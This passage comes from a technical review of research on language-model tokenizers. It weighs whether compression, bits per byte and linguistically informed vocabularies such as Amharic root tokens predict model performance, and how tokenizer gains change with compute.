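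Meister tested whether measurements of a tokenizer that need no trained model can predict how a model using it will perform. Some predicted bits per byte. The best predictor was how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, which had a rank correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte across the 31 languages in the training data, compared with −0.51 for compression rate. Neither measurement significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, or on MBPP, a test of writing short programs.

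Only two of the 14 measurements predicted either of those scores. One of them, how well the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, correlated with scores on BLiMP. Digits have no obvious connection to grammar, so the correlation probably comes from the same kind of confounding as the 0.989 figure. Five tokenizers built with one algorithm never merge digits, and they also happened to do well on BLiMP. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), which includes results for the TokSuite models, reaches a similar conclusion.

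Schaeffer and Koyejo used a subset of Meister's released models, covering 85 tokenizers, to compare bits per byte with test scores. They computed each model's bits per byte on the benchmark's questions and reference answers, so both measures came from the same material. If lower bits per byte meant better performance, the correlations would be strongly negative. Chance differences between training runs limit how strong the correlations can be, so the table also gives that limit.

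| Test | Correlation with bits per byte | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP (short programs) | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programs) | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and all four correlations are less than half the highest value possible given the noise.

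Tomasz Limisiewicz, who led the study of compression rates, objected that the loss should be measured on held-out training text, where it is a good but imperfect early signal. His objection has some support, since the loss on that text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K. But the correlation was only −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP, and when Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the loss on multilingual text, the models with higher loss did better on both MBPP and BLiMP. Because the correlation can change sign with the choice of text, the loss isn't much use for choosing between similar tokenizers.

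All these models are also about the same size and were trained on the same documents, so their losses are close together. A weak correlation between loss and ability among them is compatible with a strong one across models of very different sizes. Small differences in loss can arise by chance. When Meister retrained some models, changing only the random starting point, their bits per byte had a standard deviation of 0.0011. The 20 best new tokenizers are within 0.007 of one another, and most neighbours in the ranking differ by less than one standard deviation.

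Larger differences in bits per byte can mislead when the models also differ in how they learn. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) is a study of distilling subword models into byte-level ones. All the billion-parameter byte-level models had lower bits per byte than the subword model trained in the ordinary way, yet they did worse on the tests. The researchers suggest that the byte-level models had used more computation on each piece of text but had been trained on less text.

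### Where the bits go

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the mismatch by splitting the number of bits that a model needs for a correct answer into three parts:

bits = −log₂ P(an acceptable answer) − log₂ P(the right one, given that) − log₂ P(this exact wording, given that)

They call these the format, decision and rendering terms. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One model gives the four a total probability of 5% and puts 60% of that on the right one. The right answer has a probability of 3%, so the loss is 5.1 bits, 4.3 from format and 0.7 from the decision. A second model gives the four a total of 10% and puts half of that on the right one, for a loss of 4.3 bits, 3.3 from format and 1.0 from the decision. The second model has the lower loss, but the first is better at telling the right answer from the wrong ones. The result of a multiple-choice test depends only on which of the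 four answers is most probable, so the format term can't affect it.

Bits per byte depends on exact wording even when many texts count as correct. A program can pass its tests with any variable names, but bits per byte penalizes a model for giving low probability to the names in the reference solution. Any score that only the true distribution over exact texts can maximize has this property, because it must give a lower score to a model that matches the true distribution over outcomes but words them differently.

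To find out which term a change of tokenizer affects, Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 released models from TokSuite and TokEval on four multiple-choice tests, once on the letter of the right option and once on its full text. This gave 16 conditions across the two sets of models. Each option is a single string, so there is no rendering term. In every condition, the decision term accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers, and usually for much less.

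The split also suggests a better way to compare tokenizers. On HellaSwag, accuracy across Meister's tokenizers had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the decision term and −0.81 with the full number of bits. On a set of easy science questions, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.37. On MMLU, the two tracked accuracy about equally well. Researchers who compare tokenizers on multiple-choice tests could report the decision term with no extra work. It is smoother than accuracy and, unlike the full number of bits, leaves out the part that accuracy ignores.

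### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Even with a better way to score models, we still have to decide which of six quantities to hold equal when comparing them: parameters, training computation, amount of training text, context length, computation needed to run the model, and knowledge given to each model in advance. Models with different tokenizers can't match on all six. Training computation is C ≈ 6 × N × B / T, where N is the number of parameters, B is the amount of training text in bytes, and T is the average number of bytes per token. If T changes, at least one of C, N and B must change too.

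Suppose the baseline has a billion parameters, 4 bytes per token and a training budget of 10^20 FLOPs, and a new tokenizer reaches 6 bytes per token. The table shows three ways to compare them. Inference compute is estimated at two operations per parameter per token, excluding the output table.

| | Parameters | Training FLOPs | Text read | FLOPs per byte to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 4 bytes per token | 1.0 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 67 billion bytes | 0.50 billion |
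| Same size and training FLOPs | 1.0 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 100 billion bytes | 0.33 billion |
| Same size and text | 1.0 billion | 0.67 × 10^20 | 67 billion bytes | 0.33 billion |
| Same training FLOPs and text | 1.5 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 67 billion bytes | 0.50 billion |

If the second-row model beats the baseline, the extra text may be the reason. If the third-row model only matches the baseline, its tokenizer has still saved a third of the computation. The last-row model has 50% more parameters, so its success would show that a tokenizer can save enough computation to run a larger network, which is nearly the opposite of replacing one.

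A claim that tokens replaced parameters should include both the dense and total parameter counts, which can differ greatly. In Meister's models, for example, only 682 million of the 1.27 billion parameters are in the main network.

Models being compared should have the same context length in bytes. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about 16,000 bytes at 4 bytes per token and about 25,000 at 6, so a model with longer tokens can use information that doesn't fit in the baseline's window. Cutting the longer-token model's window to about 2,700 tokens makes the two equal. It also splits the same text into more windows, which changes the batch size or the number of training steps. In the SuperBPE follow-up, those changes affected test scores more than the tokenizer did.

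Prior knowledge is the hardest quantity to equalise, and comparisons often leave it out. It includes labels, expert alignments, structures and the corpus used to build the vocabulary. In one of Meister's runs, the vocabulary came from English and five other common languages, although the model trained on 31. This model had the lowest bits per byte in the main group on validation text, in which English had the largest share, but it fell behind on an evaluation that weighted all 31 languages equally. Its vocabulary favoured the languages with the largest shares of the validation text, so the ranking depended partly on the choice of evaluation text.

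Meister found that on 184 languages absent from both the tokenizers' and the models' training data, models whose tokenizers cut text into more pieces tended to have lower bits per byte. This likely reflects less confident predictions rather than better knowledge of the languages. A specialised vocabulary probably falls back on something close to single bytes, and the model spreads its probability widely over them. A broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble languages the model knows, so the model makes confident wrong predictions, which the loss penalises heavily.

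### Four ways to run the experiment

The useful design that takes the fewest resources changes only the tokenizer, as in TokSuite and TokEval, but these two studies held different quantities fixed. In TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens, so some read over four times as much text as others. They argued that equal text would leave some models under-trained and others over-trained, because the number of training steps would differ. In TokEval, Meister gave every model the same documents, which took between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens depending on the tokenizer. This range is much narrower than TokSuite's, partly because Meister left out extremes such as single-byte tokens.

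Swapping the tokenizer can show that it makes a difference at one model size and budget, and repeated runs can show whether that difference is larger than random variation. Neither measures how many extra parameters would produce the same gain. An improvement of 0.01 bits per byte might be equivalent to making the network 2% larger or 20% larger.

To measure how much model size better tokens can replace, researchers need baseline models of several sizes that use the usual tokenizer. Suppose that baselines with 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters score 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88 bits per byte, and that a 200-million-parameter model with informed tokens scores 0.92. That score is three quarters of the way from 0.95 to 0.91, so on a logarithmic scale of size, the matching baseline has 200 × 2^0.75, or about 336 million parameters. The informed model therefore matches a baseline 1.7 times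 its size. If it also had 100 million parameters in extra table rows, its total would be 300 million, and the factor would drop to 1.1. Baselines trained with different amounts of computation give the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the baseline's computation must grow to match the new model.

Kocur compared plain Polish models with ones that had pair and triple tables this way, and showed that each model size needs its own tuning. A series of model sizes is only informative where performance keeps improving with size, and ESM-2's did not on the protein search.

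Still, a ladder with a single informed model on it gives one factor at one size, which may not hold for a network ten times larger. A grid addresses this by pairing every tokenizer with every model size. Tao and colleagues trained such a grid, counting data in characters and keeping vocabulary parameters separate from the rest, as a fair comparison requires. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied compression rate, network size and budget together. Researchers can use a grid to see whether the lines for two tokenizers converge, stay parallel or cross as models grow. The results have to be compared one size at a time, as the collapse from 0.989 to 0.057 shows, and the number of runs grows quickly.

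Small models may make it practical to compare many tokenizers. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models can accurately predict which tokenizers will make a significant difference in larger ones. It also found that the tokenizer had negligible effects on English tasks, so its method may be most useful for multilingual models. Predictions made without training any model are less dependable. Meister's formula, which uses only measurements of the tokenizer, ranked the Llama 3 tokenizer first of 40 for bits per byte on validation text, but the model trained with it came 21st.

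None of these designs separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of the knowledge used to build them. If an informed vocabulary beats byte-pair encoding on a full grid, the reason may be only that the baseline lacked that knowledge. The fourth design gives the baseline the same knowledge by another route. The version of ESM-2 that Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned on LEMON's labels is a partial example, because it was trained on the labels but not given the conserved segments.

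A fuller version for proteins would keep one token per residue and add an extra input at each position identifying the residue's conserved segment. That model would have all the information in LEMON's vocabulary, but its sequence would be 3.3 times longer. If it matched LEMON with the same text and number of dense parameters, the segment information would have replaced the parameters, and packing it into tokens would have saved only computation. If it did worse, the longer tokens themselves would have contributed something. The same approach would work for arithmetic, by adding separators between groups of three digits instead of changing the tokenizer.

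## What a tokenizer supplies besides compression

If tokens help a model only by shortening its input, any vocabulary with the same compression rate should work equally well, and expert knowledge adds nothing. One way to test this is to keep the sequence long and give the model the tokenizer's information in another way. Gigant and colleagues did roughly this for English text in April 2026.

Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on single bytes, then added the supposed benefits of subword tokens one at a time, using the Llama 3 tokenizer wherever they needed subword boundaries. Every version ran for 100,000 steps on educational web text. Most of the additions were removed after the first 50,000 steps, so any lead those versions had at the end had to come from what the model had already learned.

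| Supposed benefit of subword tokens | How the researchers simulated it with bytes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A large vocabulary adds parameters but little computation | Extra embeddings for strings of up to three bytes, 71 million parameters in all | Small gain |
| 2. The model reads more text for the same computation | Four bytes packed into each position | Large gain |
| 3. The end of a subword gives away the next bytes | A flag on the last byte of each subword | Large gain, which vanished without the flags |
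| 4. Boundaries point to meaningful units | A flag on the first byte of each subword | Gain, which survived without the flags |
| 5. Distances count subwords, not bytes | One position number for all the bytes of a subword | Some gain, which mostly vanished afterwards |
| 6. Loss per subword is a better target than loss per byte | Loss averaged over subwords | Very little change |
| 7. Predicting several bytes at once teaches more | Prediction of the whole next subword | Worse than the baseline |

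### More text for the same computation

In the second simulation, the model added up the embeddings of four neighbouring bytes and predicted the first byte of the next group. Over 50,000 steps it read about 210 billion bytes, while the baseline read 52 billion using the same amount of computation. After switching back to single bytes, the model soon overtook the baseline and stayed ahead.

The groups ignored word boundaries, and a plain sum loses the order of the bytes, so "stop" and "post" look the same. The large gain from such uninformed groups strongly supports the view that tokenizers mainly save computation. Some of the gain may have come from longer context, though, because a window of 8,192 groups covers four times as much text as a window of 8,192 bytes.

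The sixth simulation changes less than it seems to. On any passage, the two losses differ only by a factor equal to the number of subwords per byte, so averaging over subwords only gives some passages more weight. A passage with six bytes per subword counts 1.5 times as much as one with four. In the seventh, the model made a prediction only at the last byte of each subword, about 1,700 times in a window of 8,192 bytes. It was therefore trained on far fewer predictions per step than the baseline, which may partly explain why it did worse.

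The extra embeddings did more for a much smaller model of 68 million parameters. The embedding table had only 71 million parameters, compared with the 13 billion that Huang and colleagues used, so the small gain doesn't contradict their result.

### Why the end of a token gives something away

Suppose the text so far ends in "the". A byte-level model has to allow for "then", "they" and "there". If a flag marks the "e" as the last byte of a subword, these continuations become very unlikely, because a large vocabulary has single tokens for such common words and the tokenizer would have used them. The next byte is almost certainly a space or a punctuation mark. The tokenizer needs later bytes to place the flag, so the flag contains information about bytes the model is supposed to predict.

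A flag on the first byte of a subword comes one byte later. By then the model has read the byte that settled the question, so the flag says where a unit began and almost nothing about what follows. (As Minixhofer and colleagues found, one extra byte is nearly always enough.)

Both kinds of flag lowered the loss when they were available to the model, and end flags lowered it more. Gigant and colleagues then trained models with the flags and tested them without. The model trained with start flags still beat the baseline, but the one trained with end flags did not, probably because it had come to rely on them.

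The start flags are the best direct evidence that a tokenizer supplies something besides compression. They left the model better at predicting plain bytes, even though they didn't shorten the sequence. The flags are an inductive bias in the strict sense, since they steered the model towards a better solution that it could have found without them. This result also agrees with the compression study by Limisiewicz and colleagues, in which well-placed boundaries did better than fixed-length groups.

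Gigant and colleagues attribute the benefit to subwords resembling the meaningful units of English. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they took the boundaries from byte-pair encoding, which merges strings based only on how often they occur. They would need a control with the same number of boundary flags in arbitrary places, and ideally another with flags between real word parts. They also tested the effects separately, so some may overlap or reinforce each other, and they tested mostly at one size and only in English. Because they report the results as loss curves, it is hard to say how much of the gap between bytes and subwords each effect explains.

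### Fewer tokens and worse models

*Tokenization Is More Than Compression* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) raised earlier doubts about compression. It introduced PathPiece, a tokenizer that always splits a text into the fewest tokens its vocabulary allows. PathPiece treats the gaps between bytes as points and the vocabulary entries as links between them, and finds the shortest path from one end of the text to the other. If the vocabulary contains "un", "unh" and "hug" as well as single letters, a tokenizer that always takes the longest match splits "unhug" into unh + u + g, whereas PathPiece splits it into un + hug.

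The researchers trained 54 models of 350 million parameters each, covering 18 tokenizer designs at three vocabulary sizes, and tested them on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 32%. The cleanest comparison keeps the vocabulary fixed and changes only how the tokenizer applies it. The researchers made this comparison with two vocabularies, one from byte-pair encoding and one from Unigram, which starts with a very large list of strings and repeatedly deletes those that matter least for the probability of the corpus.

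| Vocabulary | Its usual way of splitting text | Longest match first | Fewest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 49.0% | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| Unigram | 49.0% | 48.3% | 43.6% |

Splitting the text into as few tokens as possible lowered accuracy with both vocabularies. Across all the designs, accuracy had a 0.24 correlation with the number of tokens, so designs that produced more tokens did slightly better, if anything. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a model does more computation on a text with more tokens, which could hide some benefit of compression.

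Part of PathPiece's loss in accuracy came from where it split the text. With no restrictions on spaces, it split "The valuation is estimated to be $213M" into pieces such as "ation is", " to b" and "e $". Accuracy rose from 43.2% with this design to 45.5% when spaces could appear only at the start of a token, and to 46.7% when every space was its own token, although both rules produce more tokens. SuperBPE later showed that tokens can cross spaces without this loss if ordinary word pieces are learned first.

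PathPiece had the highest average of all the designs, 49.4%, when it used a vocabulary it had pruned from a large byte-pair one, though the top five designs were statistically tied. All the text was English.

*Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared byte-pair tokenizers trained on anywhere from zero to a million documents and found that models did better when their tokenizers compressed text more. The correlation was stronger for small models and for tasks that involve writing text. But a vocabulary learned from too few documents also has worse units, so the experiment varied their quality along with the number of tokens.

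### Two differences between two standard methods

Researchers often took the results of Schmidt and colleagues to mean that byte-pair encoding is better than Unigram because it optimizes for compression. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) points out that the two methods also search differently. Byte-pair encoding builds up its vocabulary by merging, while Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. The paper introduces the two missing combinations, a merging method that optimizes for the probability of the corpus and a pruning method that optimizes for fewer tokens.

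Both methods that aim for high probability calculate it from token frequencies alone. In merging, this favours common pairs whose tokens occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

These results are for English models with one billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 entries. The last column is accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test.

| Method | Aim | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Grammar |
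|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (byte-pair encoding) | Few tokens | 4.89 | 0.7790 | 80.5% |
| Merging | High probability | 4.86 | 0.7803 | 79.9% |
| Pruning | Few tokens | 4.55 | 0.7816 | 81.6% |
| Pruning (Unigram) | High probability | 4.12 | 0.7872 | 81.8% |

The search method mattered more than the objective. Merging methods had lower bits per byte in nearly every setting, whichever objective they used, while grammar scores followed no consistent pattern.

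At this vocabulary size, though, the tokenizers rank the same by bits per byte as by compression. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to about 98 billion bytes for the byte-pair model and 82 billion for the Unigram model. Some of the advantage of merging may come from the extra text. With vocabularies of 8,000 entries, the two rankings differ. The merging method that aims for high probability packed less text into each token than byte-pair encoding (3.74 bytes against 3.84) and still had a lower loss at all three model sizes tested, though by only one or two thousandths of a bit per byte.

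### Text that is compressed too well

An extreme test of the compression argument is to compress text far more than any vocabulary can. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) did this with a separate byte-level language model of 3 million parameters, which predicted each byte of the training text. Arithmetic coding then used these predictions to encode the text as a string of bits, with fewer bits for bytes to which the model had given a high probability. Each 16-bit token cut from this string held about 11 bytes of text, compared with 4.3 for a standard subword vocabulary.

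Models with up to 2 billion parameters learned nothing from these tokens and gave every token the same probability. This also happened when the compressor used only the overall frequency of each byte, so the cause was probably the coding itself and not the sophistication of the small model. To check this, a model was asked to restore a passage from its compressed version. It got 76.98% of the bytes right, compared with 76.86% for a model without the compressed version.

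A token in such a string, however, has no fixed meaning. The bits for a word depend on everything before it, so adding one word at the front of a sentence changes most of the tokens after it. With subword tokens, the rest of the sentence stays almost unchanged.

The researchers therefore restarted the coding every 16 bits, so that each token could be decoded without its neighbours. These tokens held about 5.3 bytes each, and the models now learned. The largest scored 0.94 bits per byte, while a subword model with the same number of parameters scored 0.87, which is better, despite being trained on less text (about 112 billion bytes against 139 billion). More compression and more text did not make up for less stable units, at least at the same parameter count. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the compressed model used 23% less computation per byte.

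Neural compression may still be useful as a supplement. Gigant and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, in which byte-level models trained on a mix of raw and compressed text. Above 4 billion parameters, these models did better than models trained only on raw bytes with the same computation.

Subword vocabularies compress differently, by storing common strings whole and leaving everything else in order. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) built byte-pair vocabularies from between 1,000 and 100 million characters of English and applied them to the same 10 million characters of new text. Vocabularies built from more text produced tokens that were harder to predict from their frequencies alone (the uncertainty rose from about 7 to 10.5 bits) but much easier to predict from context. Given the three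 or four preceding tokens, the uncertainty fell from about one bit to almost zero.

They conclude that the tokenizer absorbs most of the local structure of the text and leaves the network free to learn longer-range patterns. The first claim is plausible, but the near-zero figure overstates it. Ten million characters make only two or three million tokens, so most runs of four tokens occur just once, and by this measure a run that occurs once is perfectly predictable. Their test on other kinds of text is more informative. Building vocabularies from more English did not make them compress Turkish or computer code any more reliably. So a vocabulary contains information about the corpus it was built from, even if nobody put expert knowledge into it.

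### Tokens that match word parts

The knowledge of language that a tokenizer can supply is mostly about how words are formed. "Reaping" consists of "reap" and "ing", so a tokenizer that splits it into "rea" and "ping" hides its connection with "reaped". This matters more in some languages than in others. English words have few parts, but Telugu is agglutinative, meaning that speakers build long words by adding one ending after another, so many word forms are rare even though their parts are common.

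*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) tested tokenizers on Hindi, English and Telugu, which should be a good case for tokens that match word parts. Splitting words into parts before byte-pair encoding improved the results significantly, but plain Unigram tokenizers, with no linguistic help, beat the alternatives in most settings. The choice between Unigram and byte-pair encoding mattered more than how well the tokens matched word parts, and the number of tokens did not correlate with performance. A 2025 study of 70 languages by Arnett and others found that the match with word parts explained little of the difference in performance.

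Yavuz and colleagues offer thin evidence, from grammar tests in German, Spanish and Turkish, for their suggestion that pruning methods may help languages with rich word structure. Both pruning methods beat both merging methods only in German, by about one point. In Turkish, the most agglutinative of the three, one pruning method came first with 89.7% and the other last with 85.3%. Both pruning methods also had higher bits per byte than the merging methods in all three languages.

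### Roots that no substring can capture

In Semitic languages such as Amharic, a word's root is a sequence of consonants, and words are formed by adding vowels between them. The root s-b-r gives *säbbärä* (he broke), *täsäbbärä* (it was broken) and *säbari* (breaker). Each character of the Amharic script represents a consonant and a vowel together, so changing the vowel changes the character. The root therefore never appears as a string, and no vocabulary of substrings can contain it, however large.

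Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, got around this using the order of the characters in Unicode, the standard that numbers them. Amharic characters come in rows of eight, with one row per consonant, so dividing a character's position, counted from the start of the block, by eight gives the consonant, and the remainder gives the vowel. Their tokenizer uses this to turn a word into at most four tokens: a prefix, the root, the vowel pattern and a suffix.

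They then built a control that most studies lack. It splits every word in the same way but gives each word a random root token, so *säbbärä* and *säbari* no longer share one. The task was to find dates and the names of people, places and organisations in Amharic news. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false finds.

| Tokenizer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 16.7 |
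| Roots and patterns, with random roots | 21.0 |
| Roots and patterns, with real roots | 25.9 |

Only about half of the nine-point gain depended on knowing the roots. The rest came from splitting words into smaller pieces, which requires no linguistics. If the only comparison had been with byte-pair encoding, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the roots.

Antall and Saha repeated the experiment with new code, a larger network and a different way of finding roots. Real roots again did better than random ones, by 4.7 points compared with 4.9 before. But this time splitting the text more finely hurt performance by more than the real roots helped, so the informed tokenizer did worse overall than byte-pair encoding.

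How a model represents a word that spans several tokens, a detail that papers often leave out, had an even larger effect. To label such a word, a model can use its internal state at the first token or the average over all of them, and this choice moved scores by up to 13.4 points. The root tokenizer in the first study beat byte-pair encoding when the model used the average, but every such comparison reversed when it used the first token, which is the usual default. In two large pretrained models, the choice changed scores by less than a point.

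The effect of the roots is well established, but only for networks of one or two million parameters trained on 1,750 labelled sentences, and all the scores are poor. In the second study, the results were less certain under a stricter control that also preserved how many words share each root, because one unusually good run accounted for much of the advantage.

### Units learned together with the model

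A model that chooses its own units might learn word parts without a linguist's help. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) examines the units that two such models learn in 18 languages. H-Net places boundaries between bytes. The subword segmental language model (SSLM) adds up the probabilities of every possible way of splitting a text, so training favours the splits that make the text most predictable. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers limited units to five characters. The models had only 2 to 3 million parameters, and the text for each language was equivalent to 250,000 English sentences, adjusted for how many bytes the language needs.

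H-Net and the SSLM learned very different units. H-Net's boundaries matched real word parts poorly, with an F1 score below 0.1 (out of 1) in every language, and its units averaged 17 to 18.5 characters in languages with non-Latin scripts. The SSLM's F1 score ranged from 0.26 for Telugu to 0.65 for Hindi and was usually higher than byte-pair encoding's.

In English, the SSLM changed its split of "reaping" from "rea + ping" to "reap + ing" within 750 training steps. In Tamil, it correctly split *vakuttu* into *vaku* and *ttu* at step 450 but had abandoned that split by step 7,150. Morphemes are evidently not always the units that make text easiest to predict, even for a model that can use them.

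To test whether the learned units are useful, the researchers split a corpus of 10 million sentences with the SSLM and built ordinary vocabularies on the result. For comparison, they also built vocabularies on the corpus split by Morfessor, a program that finds word parts statistically, and on the unsplit corpus. They trained a 12-million-parameter BERT model with each vocabulary and tested it on judging sentiment, labelling parts of speech, finding names and analysing sentence structure. The table averages the scores over these four tasks and three vocabulary methods (byte-pair encoding, Unigram and WordPiece).

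| Language | No splitting first | Split by Morfessor | Split by the SSLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 |
| Telugu | 79.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| Hindi | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 |

Morfessor's word parts raised scores by about a point in Telugu and half a point in English, and made no real difference in Hindi. The learned units were no better than ordinary ones overall. Morfessor's largest gain over byte-pair encoding was in analysing Telugu sentences, where the score rose from 66.3 to 69.2.

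Vemula and Krishnamurthy put more weight on perplexity, which fell by 45 to 71% with the SSLM's units and by less in larger models. But they average perplexity per token, which favours short pieces, as loss per token does. It was also a poor guide to usefulness in their own results. In Hindi, a method called SaGe had the lowest perplexity, close to the perfect score of 1, yet its model scored 70.1 on sentence structure, 18 points below plain byte-pair encoding.

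## Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

The Amharic roots and the subword boundary flags helped networks of one size. Whether such help can replace scale depends on whether it persists as networks and budgets grow. If it can, a tokenizer that helps a small model as much as doubling its computation should help a large one by about as much. But the gain should shrink if a larger model with more text can learn for itself what the tokens supplied.

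The gap in loss between two tokenizers is a poor guide to whether the gain shrinks as models grow, because each doubling of computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the scaling study by Limisiewicz and colleagues, models with the Llama 3 tokenizer lowered their loss by 0.028 bits per byte when the budget doubled from 10^20 to 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, but by only 0.018 when it doubled from 10^21. A gap of 0.018 bits per byte is therefore equivalent to using about 1.6 times the computation at the smaller budget and twice the computation at the larger one.

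### Turning losses into computation

The compute-equivalent gain corrects for the flattening. Limisiewicz and colleagues published the lowest loss at each budget but not this gain, so the figures below are calculated from their losses.

Their character-level models reached 1.0519 bits per byte with 10^20 FLOPs. Models with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which uses byte-pair encoding, reached 1.0635 with 10^19 FLOPs and 1.0214 with 2 × 10^19. Interpolation between these two results, on a logarithmic scale of computation, gives about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs for the tokenized models to reach 1.0519. The character-level models used 8.3 times as much, so the gain is 8.3.

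| Computation of the baseline (FLOPs) | Llama 3 tokenizer against single characters | 4-byte groups against single bytes | Full Llama 3 vocabulary against one with 90% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 1.23 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 1.19 |
| 5 × 10^20 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.17 |
| 10^21 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 6.1 | 2.3 | about 0.95 |

As models grow, the gain over characters falls from about 8 to about 6 and then stays there. The early figures may be too high, because the large character vocabulary handicaps small networks most. The models in the middle column group bytes internally, so the models being compared differ only in how long the groups are. Their gain is smaller and declines slowly. The gain from the last 90% of the Llama 3 vocabulary disappears.

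SuperBPE, whose tokens are longer than those of ordinary byte-pair encoding, also did relatively worse as computation increased. By the same calculation, models with the Llama 3 tokenizer needed about 85% as much computation as SuperBPE models to reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOPs, and about 67% as much at 2 × 10^21.

All of these factors inherit the flaws of bits per byte. An untrained model that guesses uniformly scores about 17 bits per byte over the 148,000 characters and 3.7 over the Llama 3 vocabulary, so the vocabulary accounts for part of the difference between them before any training. The middle column avoids this problem because both models predict single bytes and start from 8 bits per byte. The last entry in the right-hand column reflects a difference of 0.0013 bits per byte, about as large as the variation Meister saw between repeated runs of one model, so it is best treated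 as a tie. Bits per byte also tracks test scores poorly among models of similar quality, so a sixfold gain in loss may not mean a sixfold gain in ability.

### When do bytes catch up?

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* reports a similar comparison between plain byte-level transformers and subword models using Llama 2's 32,000-entry tokenizer, with the learning rate tuned in each case. To reach 1.0 bits per byte, the byte-level models needed 2.3 × 10^20 FLOPs and the subword models 2.9 × 10^19, a 7.9-fold gain. To reach 0.8, the figures were 2.7 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^21, a 2.3-fold gain. The researchers expect the two to perform equally at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

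That forecast is less certain than the trend. The largest training run used 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the fitted formula has no floor on the loss, so two such curves with different slopes always cross. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a floor of about 0.7 bits per byte. If both kinds of model approach the same floor, the gap in loss can close even if the byte-level model never uses its computation as well as the subword model does.

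To find out why bytes catch up, the researchers also measured how uncertain a trained byte-level model was about each next byte. Its uncertainty tended to peak at the first letter of a Llama 2 token, and using that uncertainty to detect token starts gave an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. The network had apparently learned much of the segmentation that a tokenizer would have given it, as one would expect if the tokenizer is a temporary aid. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since the start of a word is hard for any model to predict.

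The gain lasts much longer for masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting with every token hidden and revealing them in any order. To reach 1.2 bits per byte, byte-level diffusion models needed 34 times as much computation as subword ones. At 1.0 bits per byte, the projected factor is still about 20. The projected break-even point is 4 × 10^26 FLOPs, which is so far beyond the data that it suggests little more than that break-even is not close.

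Test scores show the same contrast. These are averages over seven sets of questions, in percent.

| | Subword model, 717 million parameters | Byte-level model, 180 million, same computation | Byte-level model, 717 million, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | 46.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 |
| Masked diffusion | 40.7 | 37.7 | 36.8 |

Quadrupling the byte-level network closed more than half of the gap for ordinary models and none of it for diffusion models.

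To find out why, the researchers trained ordinary next-token models on text in scrambled order. Shuffling a whole passage hurt byte-level models far more than subword models, because a subword still carries some meaning without its neighbours and a single byte carries almost none. Byte-level models recovered best when the shuffling stayed within blocks of eight bytes and the blocks kept their order. They seem to depend on an unbroken history, which masked diffusion removes. So how long a tokenizer stays useful depends on the training task as well as model size.

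### The law that recommends larger vocabularies

If vocabulary were only a temporary aid, large models should get by with small ones. Tao and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2024. They estimated the computation for training as

C ≈ 6 × (N + V × d) × H × f(V)

where N is the number of parameters in the main network, V the number of vocabulary entries, d the length of a row in the output table, H the number of characters of training text and f(V) the average number of tokens per character. From tokenizers of many sizes they fitted

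f(V) = 0.0064 × ln²V − 0.1581 × ln V + 1.2047

A larger vocabulary increases V × d and decreases f(V). Which change matters more depends on the size of the main network. Doubling the vocabulary from 32,000 to 64,000 entries shows this in two illustrative networks with plausible row lengths.

| | 50 million parameters, rows of 768 | 3 billion parameters, rows of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Output table before doubling | 25 million parameters | 102 million parameters |
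| Output table after doubling | 49 million parameters | 205 million parameters |
| Change in computation per token | +33% | +3% |
| Change in the number of tokens | −6% | −6% |
| Change in computation per character | +25% | −3% |

The longer table adds proportionally much more to the small network than to the large one, which still benefits from shorter sequences. Large training budgets also allow for more text, which gives rare tokens more training.

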